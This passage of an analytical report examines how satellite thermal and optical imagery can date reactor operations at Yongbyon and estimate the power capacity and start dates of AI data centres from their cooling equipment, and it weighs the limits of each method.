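Heat in the laboratory building does not reliably show whether reprocessing is under way. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* found that the laboratory grew clearly warmer in Landsat images from February 2016, in line with other evidence of reprocessing. It was still warm on 23 August, when the campaign had probably finished. Reprocessing might have continued, a follow-up operation might have produced the heat, or the building might have cooled slowly in hot weather. The laboratory's dark roofs had also warmed in the summer of 2015, when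 nobody suspected reprocessing.

### When did the light-water reactor start?

The light-water reactor looked complete from outside in 2013 but showed no clear sign of operation for another ten years. Analysts had several kinds of image from the autumn of 2023, and each kind gives a different date for when the reactor started operating.

The warm water gives the narrowest range of dates. Lewis and Schmerler published a list of their images, recording whether each showed discharge at the larger of the reactor's two outlets. They saw none on 7 October and a strong flow in both images from 10 October. All 58 images from then until 21 December show discharge, with no gap longer than five days. This dates the start of steady flow to within three days. Discharge also appears in one of two images from 4 October, perhaps because of a short test.

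Thermal images give a wider window. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes images from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite. On 28 October there was little heat where a working site should have shown it. The 17 November image looked different, but haze made strong signals hard to distinguish. Warm water and heat over both reactors were clear on 23 November and still visible on 6 December. Taken alone, these images show that clear heat appeared at some point in the 26 days between 28 October and 23 November. A clear view on 17 November would have narrowed the window to 20 days if it showed heat, or to six if it did not.

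The two records are hard to reconcile because water was already flowing on 28 October. Operators may have run the pumps for weeks before they had much heat to remove, or the October thermal image may have understated the heat. SatVu describes weak signals across the site, yet according to the IAEA, the 5 MWe reactor had restarted earlier that month after a long shutdown. If a working reactor looked cool that day, a cool reading at the neighbouring reactor is poor evidence that it was off.

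During a cold spell in mid-December, the IAEA saw melting ice and steam at the outflow. It concluded that the water was warm and that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. The water had warmed by mid-December at the latest, but it may have warmed earlier, before the cold made the heat visible. In a statement that month, the IAEA (2023) added that it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

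Others doubted that the heat came from a chain reaction. 38 North's *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) used the same SatVu images and found that the light-water reactor's discharge was hotter and larger than the 5 MWe reactor's, but its dome was much cooler than the 5 MWe reactor's building. The dome has a containment wall about 0.9 metres thick, but 38 North doubted that this could hide most of the heat. It proposed that the reactor was either running at low power or undergoing tests in which a temporary heater warmed the water. A hot spot at the electrical switchyard would fit a test that drew power from the grid.

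Ha, Hwang and Koh (2024), in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR)*, reached a similar view from a Landsat image of 24 December. The river was about 6 °C warmer near the outlet than upstream, but the reactor area was only about 1 °C warmer than its surroundings. Temperature alone cannot decide between a reactor and a heater, because the heat a stream carries also depends on how much water is flowing:

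P = m × c × ΔT

Here P is the heat in watts, m is the flow in kilograms per second, c is 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree, and ΔT is the rise in temperature. A 6 °C rise takes about 100 MW if the flow is four tonnes a second, but only about 10 MW if it is 0.4 tonnes a second. Analysts can estimate the river's surface temperature from satellite data, but they mostly have to guess the flow in a buried pipe.

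In November 2025, 38 North still thought the reactor was probably in pre-operational testing. The IAEA, however, assessed that it had been operating for about 70% of the year to August 2025, and Burkhard and Bridges thought its fuel might already contain several kilograms of plutonium. These analysts disagree about what the reactor was doing, but they broadly agree about when the water flowed. For instance, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2024) dates one stop to between 10 and 17 March 2024, and the IAEA puts it in mid-March.

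### Testing Landsat against 27 months of operation

The reactors also provide a rare chance to count errors. The Landsat series that CSIS used for the centrifuge plant, 29 images from January 2022 to March 2024, also covers the reactors, and CSIS compared it with what other sources said about them. To compare seasons, CSIS rescaled the temperatures in each image so that a building's warmth was relative to its surroundings. The second part of the study names 19 of the 27 months in its categories:

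| Thermal pattern | At least one reactor running | 5 MWe reactor reportedly interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 months | 0 months |
| Weak or none | 8 months | 3 months |

Landsat missed a running reactor in eight of the 16 classified months in which at least one was running. Seven of those months showed a weak pattern, and February 2023 showed none. On 7 February 2023, Landsat showed nothing distinct over the 5 MWe reactor, although water had been pouring from its discharge pipe three days earlier. There may be more misses among the eight months that the study does not classify. For example, an image from 13 March 2024 showed no significant pattern at either reactor.

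CSIS thinks the most likely reason for the misses is that Landsat is not sensitive enough. A reactor at low power might also give off too little heat, and a building needs hours or days to warm up after a restart. Some apparent misses could come from errors in the operating record. Short stops are a particular problem. The IAEA counted eleven at the 5 MWe reactor between August 2023 and August 2024, each lasting only a few days, and even two satellites that together pass every eight days could miss many of them.

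CSIS places more weight on the empty cell in the table, which shows no false positives. It concludes that a strong pattern alone would make it reasonable to think the reactors were operating. The data give this only modest support, because even if a stopped reactor looked hot half the time, three stopped months would all look cool one time in eight.

The evidence for a shutdown is also stronger in some of the three months than in others. The image of 27 September 2023 falls inside a well-documented shutdown. The image of 11 November 2022 comes just before or during an interruption that CSIS can date only to mid-November. For the April image, the study gives the year as 2022 in one place and 2023 in another. The image is dated 17 April, and the discharge record the study cites shows water flowing from 12 to 20 April, so that reading may be another miss. None of the three months is in high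 summer, when sunshine on an idle building would be most likely to produce a false alarm.

The study's firmer result is that a weak reading is only slight evidence that the reactor has stopped. An analyst who was 90% sure that the reactor was running should still be about 82% sure after a weak reading, because by these counts a running reactor gives weak readings half the time and a stopped one always does. A series of weak readings would be stronger evidence if each weak reading from a running reactor had a separate cause, such as a windy day. But a lasting change to the building could make every reading weak even while the reactor was running.

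### A reactor colder than the river

Such a change came in 2025, when workers removed years of rust and soil from the roof and walls of the 5 MWe reactor building between 30 April and 27 July, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025). 38 North later added that they had painted the walls and either resealed or replaced the roof. Warm water kept flowing into the river throughout.

In Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, remote-sensing specialist Bruce Songhak Chung compared Landsat temperatures from before and after the work. A later Daily NK article added two winter readings.

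| Date | Reactor building or area | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | 22 to 23 °C | Area average 19 °C |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4 °C | Discharge water near the bank 8 °C |
| 21 December 2025 | −5 to −6 °C | River 0 to −1 °C |
| 22 January 2026 | −14 to −15 °C | About the same as the forest across the river |

The 5 MWe reactor did not shut down in the summer of 2025, although an analyst who had only the thermal record would have concluded that it did. Burkhard and Bridges show an image from 5 December, with snow on the ground, in which hot water leaves the reactor and steam rises from its turbine building. The IAEA also judged in November that the reactor was still operating.

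The reactor building was colder than the river, as any unheated roof would be on a −5 °C morning, because water at a river's surface stays close to 0 °C until it freezes. But the building had a working reactor inside, so its unheated appearance still needs explaining, as does the fact that on 3 November it was cooler than the buildings around it.

Chung's explanation is thermal cladding, probably urethane foam or something similar on the walls and roof. The heat balance used for Portsmouth implies that a hall at 20 °C under freezing air would warm an uninsulated roof to about 5 °C above the air temperature, and that five centimetres of foam would cut the difference to less than 1 °C. But insulation alone should not make a roof colder than neighbouring roofs on a sunny morning, which is when Landsat passes. It stops the sun's heat from escaping downwards, so a dark insulated roof gets hotter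 in sunshine. The new surface is bright, however, and reflects much of the sunlight that had warmed the old, rusty roof. Foam and pale paint together could produce all four readings.

A roof surface with low emissivity would also make the building look colder in the images, without keeping any heat in. Overestimating the emissivity by 6 or 7% would lower the temperature reading by about 5 °C. Bare metal could easily cause an error that large, but ordinary paint of any colour radiates about as well as concrete. This explanation depends on what the new roof is made of, and 38 North says only that the roof was resealed or replaced.

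Fresh snow could help to show whether the new roof is insulated or just shiny or pale. Snow would stay on an insulated roof, but heat from below would still melt it on the other kind. On 31 January 2025, before the work, the roofs of the reactor and its turbine building were both bare of snow. An image taken the morning after a similar snowfall would show whether the new roof still lets heat through.

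Either material could have been installed to hide the building's heat deliberately. Chung leaves the question open, although he notes that North Korea uses cladding on important facilities both to save heat and to block its radiation. There is a good case for ordinary maintenance. The building dates from the 1980s and had visibly decayed, and workers renovated neighbouring buildings at the same time, as part of a wider programme that began in 2022. The work would also have concealed little, since it covered heat that Landsat had often missed anyway and left the steam and warm water visible. Insulation with a paler surface, installed mainly as upkeep, seems the most likely explanation, but satellite images cannot rule out that someone also welcomed its effect on foreign sensors.

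### The IAEA's findings in 2026

The IAEA continued to treat the 5 MWe reactor as active after the resurfacing. On 2 March 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was probably still in its seventh operating cycle (India Strategic, 2026). The agency dates the start of that cycle to mid-October 2024, according to Burkhard and Bridges. By 15 April Grossi was describing a "rapid increase" in the reactor's operations and more activity at the light-water reactor and the reprocessing plant (Euronews, 2026).

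The agency's most precise recent dates are for construction. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) quotes Grossi on 18 November as saying that a further extension to the original enrichment plant had been under construction since mid-September and was complete on the outside by late October. Those dates are for the building's shell and do not show when centrifuges might run inside it.

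The IAEA needed a view of the interior to determine the purpose of another new building on the site. Analysts had watched workers put on the roof by June 2025 and install six probable heat exchangers from that September, and they suspected an enrichment plant from the building's size and layout. The agency identified it as one in a report of 28 August 2026, after comparing satellite images with photographs that North Korea had released. The photographs came from Kim Jong Un's visit in June and showed centrifuges on both floors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

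## Estimating a data centre's capacity from its cooling equipment

At Yongbyon, outside analysts could count the probable heat exchangers on the newest enrichment building months before any photograph showed the centrifuges. Data centres also keep their chips indoors but most of their cooling equipment outside, and the size of that equipment limits how much electricity the site can use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says the group concentrates on cooling because it often has little direct information about a site's power. It can estimate the power from the cooling, and then the amount of computing and the cost from the power.

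### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually begins its searches for data centres with written sources rather than images. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media among its leads. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county in Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

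Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along its sides and have no fans. A substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States, the substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top, but in China it is often inside its own building, with only the cables showing. The Federation of American Scientists takes a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays to be a warehouse.

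*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started from known addresses and used images to check that each one fell on a building that could reasonably be a large data centre. Its stated limitations are that the images may be out of date, that an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and that the newest sites may not appear at all.

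Without any leads, a satellite search depends on how much a data centre stands out, and small ones hardly do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which would be unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW one fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

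The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's performance in that range is unknown. Still, 10 MW is well below the 28 MW that 16,000 H100 chips would need, so a building that houses a large training run on its own ought to stand out unless the operator has disguised it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a disguised site with as many as 100,000 chips.

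The number of candidates above 10 MW is also manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, for all purposes. Construction has been rapid since, but a government could still check a list of a few thousand sites one by one. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 100 kW, and these would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

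Epoch AI's database shows how much a small group can learn from public information. At launch it covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the world's AI computing (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). On 3 December 2026 the group estimated that it covered 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

This coverage figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI deliberately leaves out many sites. It prioritises the largest ones and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. Some others are missing because it has not found them. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together provide a significant amount of computing.

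Chip records give a rough idea of how much computing capacity could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each, though nothing suggests that a single owner holds them all. Ownership records also don't show where the chips are.

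### From fans to megawatts

Once analysts have found a site, they identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features that an image can show, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit covers. Two formulas then lead to the site's power:

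IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone draws. The estimate divides by cooling overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity should therefore be somewhat higher than IT power but lower than the site's total power.

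Peak PUE is the ratio of total capacity to IT capacity, whereas the PUE described earlier is a ratio of energy used over a period. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. On these assumptions, a site with 100 MW of IT capacity would have a total capacity of 120 or 140 MW.

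One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the first step works. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit gives the towers a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 9.1 tonnes of water a second. By the industry's usual conversion, every three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling. The permit therefore implies

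144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW,

which is within 1% of the estimate from the image.

The match is impressive, but it is for the towers' capacity, not the amount of heat that passes through them. The conversion between water flow and heat uses the same equation as at Yongbyon, with the temperature change fixed at about 5.6 °C. If the water cooled by half as much, the same flow would carry half the heat. Neither the permit nor a picture of the fans shows the actual temperature change.

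The next step, from cooling to IT power, is less convincing at Omaha. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead should lie between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling would imply 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can take some out of service, or allowed for hotter chips later. If 79 MW is right, an analyst with only the image and the formula would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

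### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value should therefore be between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates matched it almost exactly. Where it had another figure to compare against, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

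These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly using the same reference data, and a model usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones. Product specifications also suggest that the real capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half, depending partly on fan speed. Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice, but cooling capacity and IT power differ by more than a factor of two at Omaha, for unexplained reasons.

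Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. It is reassuring that they were fairly close, but Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the world, and a verifier would most need the method at sites whose owners published nothing.

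The worst known error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. The supposed towers were air-cooled condensers. Both have large fans, but a tower also cools by evaporating water, so it usually removes much more heat per fan. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same mistake had doubled the estimate for a smaller site, the result might have looked plausible.

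The model does not work for halls with no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack. For now the gap matters because Amazon is among the largest owners of AI data centres. Its site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has an IT power of 1,037 MW, the highest of any site that Epoch AI knows of.

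When analysts can't estimate capacity from the cooling equipment, they can use the backup generators instead. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Companies often install enough to power the whole site at peak demand, but some install much less, which is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Adding up the generators' capacity can therefore give a figure that is far too low. Outside the United States, there may be no public permit.

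### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study tested what optical images add at two sites. Images of Khazna's data centre in Ajman, which had contradicted the claim that its steelwork was finished, also ruled out the announced opening date. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, though data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build. An image from 22 August 2025, about halfway through the third quarter, showed that part of the main building was still bare foundation. By then Khazna had changed its schedule and expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

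Optical images come closest to dating computation when they show a building under construction. A hall with no roof cannot host a training run, so any run there must have started after the last image showing the building unfinished. The images cannot set a latest start date, because a finished hall may stand empty for months.

Images can also show that honest plans have since changed. Epoch AI found that Microsoft had paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, which a permit filed earlier could not have shown. Epoch AI has also had to correct its own forecasts. In November 2025 it expected xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, to have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, but its latest figure is 1.11 million.

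The Federation's other case was the first Colossus, also in Memphis, which was already running. Epoch AI's estimates of its power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation describes as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test, because the range would also have included a site of 220 MW or 480 MW. A count of chips gives a tighter check. The site has 200,000 GPUs. If each were a 700-watt H100, Epoch AI's general factor of 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment and its peak PUE of 1.4 would give about 340 MW. But the number of chips was disclosed by xAI and would not be visible in an image.

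The substations at Colossus are a little more useful for estimating capacity. The local utility had published a satellite image marking two of them, one of 8 MW and one planned for 150 MW. A later image shows a third, about as large as the second, so the Federation inferred that it added another 150 MW. The utility's announcement gave the same figure. This inference was possible because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation, and an analyst studying a closed country might not have such a comparison.

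Images of the site worked best for counting equipment in the open. In 2024 xAI sought permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12. An inspector can check a limit on the number of turbines from above, as with the old limits on missile silos.

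The Federation concludes that optical images are better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished site shows no visible change and outside researchers can get old images more easily than new ones. Ongoing construction does not prove that a site is idle. At Colossus, an unpaved lot with what looked like storage containers suggested that construction was continuing while the computers were running.

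### Chip type, power use and start dates

In late 2024, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation, they thought it was difficult to tell from the images how many chips there were, what type they were or how much power was consumed. The Federation accepts that optical images cannot show indoor hardware, but argues that they are useful for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. The two positions are largely compatible, and experience since 2024 supports both. Epoch AI's results show that images can often indicate roughly how much power a site could use, but it is still not possible to see from them which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

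Omaha illustrates the problem with chip type. Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. It lists the following figures for Google's three completed buildings:

| Building | Listed as operational from | Main reason for the date | IT power | Computing added, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 April 2024 | Roof complete for six months | 79 MW | 40,000 |
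| 2 | 19 November 2024 | Roof complete for eight months, cooling towers just finished | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | 30 June 2026 | Little construction work left in mid-May | 79 MW | 111,000 |

Building 3 has the same power as building 1 but almost three times the computing capacity because its chips are newer. Epoch AI usually infers which chips a building has from the owner's known purchases and the building's completion date. If Google put newer chips in building 1, the building's computing capacity could rise greatly without any change to the cooling towers.

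Heim and Pilz's point about power consumption has held up best. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, but Epoch AI says such sites typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. That is a general figure, not one measured from images of each site. If a site's estimated capacity is 100 MW, its true capacity is probably between 71 and 140 MW, so at 60–80% use its average consumption could be anywhere from about 43 to 112 MW.

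Even an exact average would not show when a data centre was running. A site that averages 70% of its capacity over a year might run at 70% throughout, or at full power for about eight and a half months and not at all for the rest. The cooling equipment would look the same in both cases.

A capacity estimate is more useful for showing what a site cannot do. A site with an estimated total capacity of 50 MW could not power 100,000 H100s, which would need about 175 MW, even if its true capacity were twice the estimate. At 50 MW, it could still power about 28,000 of them and do the same amount of computing over a longer period. Analysts can therefore use capacity to limit how fast a site could compute, but it is little help in working out when the computing takes place.

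The dates in the table have the same weakness. In each case, Epoch AI inferred that the building was running because its exterior looked finished or nearly finished. It listed building 2 as operational from 19 November 2024 but did not say it was confident of this until 21 April 2025. A 100-day training run could have begun and ended between those two dates. The building could also have started running before or after either date, and the images would have looked the same.

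Epoch AI had more evidence at Colossus 2. It judged that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operational there, partly because the gas turbines looked connected and there was little construction around them. It also relied on posts by Elon Musk, whose company operates the site. An outside analyst checking compliance with a treaty could hardly rely on the operator's word.

Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out whether a site is running. Drones can get close enough to show individual pieces of cooling equipment running. But a government can keep drones out of its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten note about aerial surveillance in general. A verifier without permission to fly would have to look for the same heat by satellite.

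## Whether a working data centre looks hot from orbit

### From the chip to the open air

In a liquid-cooled hall, most of the heat that reaches the outdoor equipment comes from the chips and is carried there by the coolant. Parts that the coolant does not reach, such as power supplies, warm the air in the hall, and air handlers move that heat to the same outdoor equipment.

Roofs, walls and pipes are opaque to thermal infrared, so a satellite sensor records only how warm their outer surfaces are. The best place to look for a data centre's heat is the equipment that releases it. An air-cooled chiller releases heat by blowing air past a coil filled with refrigerant. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and sends its heat to a cooling tower, so the tower may be the only warm equipment in view.

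The warm air itself is hard to detect. Thermal satellites use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent so that they can measure the ground, and the warm, dry air above a fan is nearly transparent too. The sensor mostly records the solid parts that the coolant and air have warmed, such as the coil, fan blades and casing.

The fan openings that release a data centre's heat are small compared with a Landsat pixel. A site that gets rid of 100 MW of heat by warming outdoor air by 10 °C has to move about 8,300 cubic metres of air a second. If the air leaves at 8 metres a second, the openings have a total area of about 1,000 square metres. If all of them lay in one 100-metre pixel and looked 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, the pixel would read 1 °C warmer. But cooling units usually stand in rows along several buildings, and if the openings were spread evenly over ten pixels, each pixel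 would read only 0.1 °C warmer.

ECOSTRESS, a thermal instrument on the International Space Station, would do slightly better than Landsat. It has 70-metre pixels and returns every four days, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). Each pixel covers about half the area of a Landsat pixel, so the same equipment would produce about twice the temperature rise, which is still small.

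A site that generates its own electricity should be easier to detect. A gas turbine that turns 35% of its fuel energy into electricity releases about 186 MW of heat for every 100 MW it generates, much of it in exhaust at several hundred degrees. The turbines would therefore give off nearly twice as much heat as the computers they supply, and at a much higher temperature.

### The roof of a modern hall

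The heat balance that Bernstein used for Portsmouth also works for a data hall. A roof like Portsmouth's passes 5 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between the air inside and outside. With air at 30 °C inside and 4 °C outside, and no sun or wind, its outer surface would settle 6.7 °C above the outside air. A well-insulated modern roof passes about 0.25 watts, so its surface would settle only about 0.4 °C above the outside air.

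A roof that covers whole Landsat pixels could in principle show a difference of 0.4 °C, since the two satellites agree with each other to within about 0.1 °C. In practice, other effects on the same insulated roof are much larger:

| Change | Effect on the roof's temperature reading |
|---|---|
| Hall at 30 °C instead of the outdoor 4 °C | +0.4 °C |
| Hall 5 °C warmer still | +0.1 °C |
| Sunlight of 500 watts per square metre, 25% absorbed | +8.5 °C |
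| Dirt that raises the absorbed share from 25% to 30% | +1.7 °C |
| 1% error in emissivity | Just under 1 °C either way |

The first effect also depends on the weather. A breeze that doubled the rate at which air cools the roof would reduce the effect to less than 0.3 °C. The effect disappears when the outdoor air is at 30 °C. On hotter days, heat flows into the hall and the roof is very slightly cooler than it would be over an empty building.

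The roof's temperature is an even worse guide to how hard the computers are working. A 10 MW data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, or 5 kilowatts per square metre, close to the figure for Portsmouth. The insulated roof lets out about 6 watts of that, or little more than 0.1%, compared with 3.5% at Portsmouth. The cooling system is meant to keep the hall's temperature steady, so it removes more heat when the computers use more power. Even if the system fell behind and the hall warmed by 5 °C, the roof would warm by only 0.1 °C. Liquid cooling further weakens the link between computing and roof temperature because much of the chips' heat never enters the hall's air.

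A data centre that looks warm in a thermal satellite image may have been heated by the sun rather than by its servers. Friedland (2025), of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, combined Landsat 8 images of the QTS Atlanta 1 data centre from January to June 2022. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings, and Friedland considered this helpful for understanding the excess heat it gives off. But Landsat's regular passes are in the morning, when sunshine could produce the same contrast over a warehouse. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of city surfaces, used reflectivity estimated from satellite images and closely matched the pattern of warm and cool areas in a midday Landsat image of Detroit. The darkest concrete came out hottest. Showing that servers warmed the Atlanta building would require comparing it with a similar building without servers, or with images of the same building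 when its servers were off.

Night images avoid the effect of sunshine, but Bernstein's equation treats the sky as being as warm as the air, and a clear night sky is effectively much colder. Under a clear sky, an insulated roof can cool to several degrees below the air temperature because little heat reaches it from below. A working data centre may therefore have one of the coldest roofs in the neighbourhood.

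### Does a data centre warm the land around it?

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) reported in *The data heat island effect* that the land surface at data-centre sites became 2.07 °C warmer on average when the sites began operating. The reported rise was still 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres, and some of it remained at 10 kilometres. If these figures were right, even a coarse thermal sensor could show to within a month when a data centre began operating.

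The team used surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 measured by MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, on a grid of 500-metre squares. It averaged them by month, removed the seasonal cycle and discarded outliers. To avoid heat from other city activities, it kept only the 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas. The rise at each site is then

rise = temperature in the opening month − average temperature over the previous k months,

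with k = 60 for the main result. Averaged over all the sites, the temperature jumps at the opening date.

The sites' computers could not have produced enough heat to cause the rise the paper attributes to them. In a highly critical blog post, Andy Masley worked through the case of a 100 MW data centre. If all its heat went into the ground within 1.6 kilometres, each square metre would receive 12.5 watts. Keeping that ground 1.5 °C warmer, the rise the paper reports, would take at least 15 watts per square metre, because a warmer surface loses heat faster. Masley thinks 2–5% of the heat might realistically reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

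By the same reasoning, warming everything within the reported reach of 4.5 kilometres by 1 °C would take at least 640 MW, which makes the shortfall larger. Few of the sites can have been anywhere near that size. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that at most 1,325 data centres in the world exceeded 10 MW, so most of the 8,472 sites were probably smaller than that.

The building itself is an obvious alternative explanation. Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C* quotes Chris Preist of the University of Bristol, who asked how much of the heat came from computing and how much from sunlight on the structure. Masley attributes nearly all of it to roofs and paving. If these are 20 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day, 2.5 hectares of them would raise the average temperature of a 500-metre square by 2 °C. A comparison with warehouses or other new buildings would have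 tested this, but Marinoni and colleagues describe none.

In November, *Environmental Research Letters* published a study that did include control sites, with Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation as lead author. Harper (2026) summarises it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. The researchers used 13 years of thermal images to follow 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, and analysed day and night separately.

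By day, the ground at the sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after data centres were built, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the change was negligible directly over the buildings and less than 0.3 °C across clusters several kilometres wide. The study's energy balance indicates that warming on the scale reported in March would need 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release.

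Twelve sites in one region cannot show what happens everywhere, and a dark roof on pale desert could have a different effect by day. The researchers did check dry and continental climates and found some warming at night, but it appeared during construction, before the servers went in, much as it would at a new warehouse. Judge (2026), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, had reached a similar view in July, calling waste heat "a minimal contributor at present" to local warming.

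The jump at the opening date is still unexplained. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks at the end, then dropped the idea about roofs and called the graph "a deep mystery". Servers are not a good explanation either, because operators usually fill a data centre over months or years. Marinoni and colleagues found almost the same rise with a 12-month baseline (2.03 °C) as with a ten-year one (2.12 °C). If the building had warmed the site during construction, the shorter baseline would have included much of that warming and given a smaller rise.

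The smallest reported rise was 0.3 °C, so no site became cooler. That also points to a problem with the data, because weather alone often shifts a month's average surface temperature by a degree or more, and among thousands of sites some must have opened during an unusually cold month. The way the sites were filtered or dated probably produced part of the pattern. The energy balance is already a strong enough reason not to use the March result to date anything.

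Data centres warm the air close to them. David Sailor and colleagues at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with fast temperature sensors around data centres in the Phoenix area, according to Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026). ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the air downwind was up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer. Jing's study puts the effect at less than 1 °C, within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents in dry climates. The Arizona figure is a maximum, so the two results may not differ much.

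A thermal satellite would probably miss this warming, because it measures the temperature of surfaces rather than air. According to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather*, surface and air temperatures can differ substantially by day but are more closely related at night. To measure the air directly, someone has to drive past the site, and a government that wanted to keep outsiders away from its data centres could prevent that.

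### Thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels

The Tokyo result concerns buildings and the land around them and does not settle whether a sharper image could show the cooling equipment at work. A 3.5-metre pixel covers about 12 square metres, so one of the large cooling-tower fans at Omaha would fill about two pixels. The small fans of an air-cooled chiller would blur together, but a row of chillers should still appear as a warm strip.

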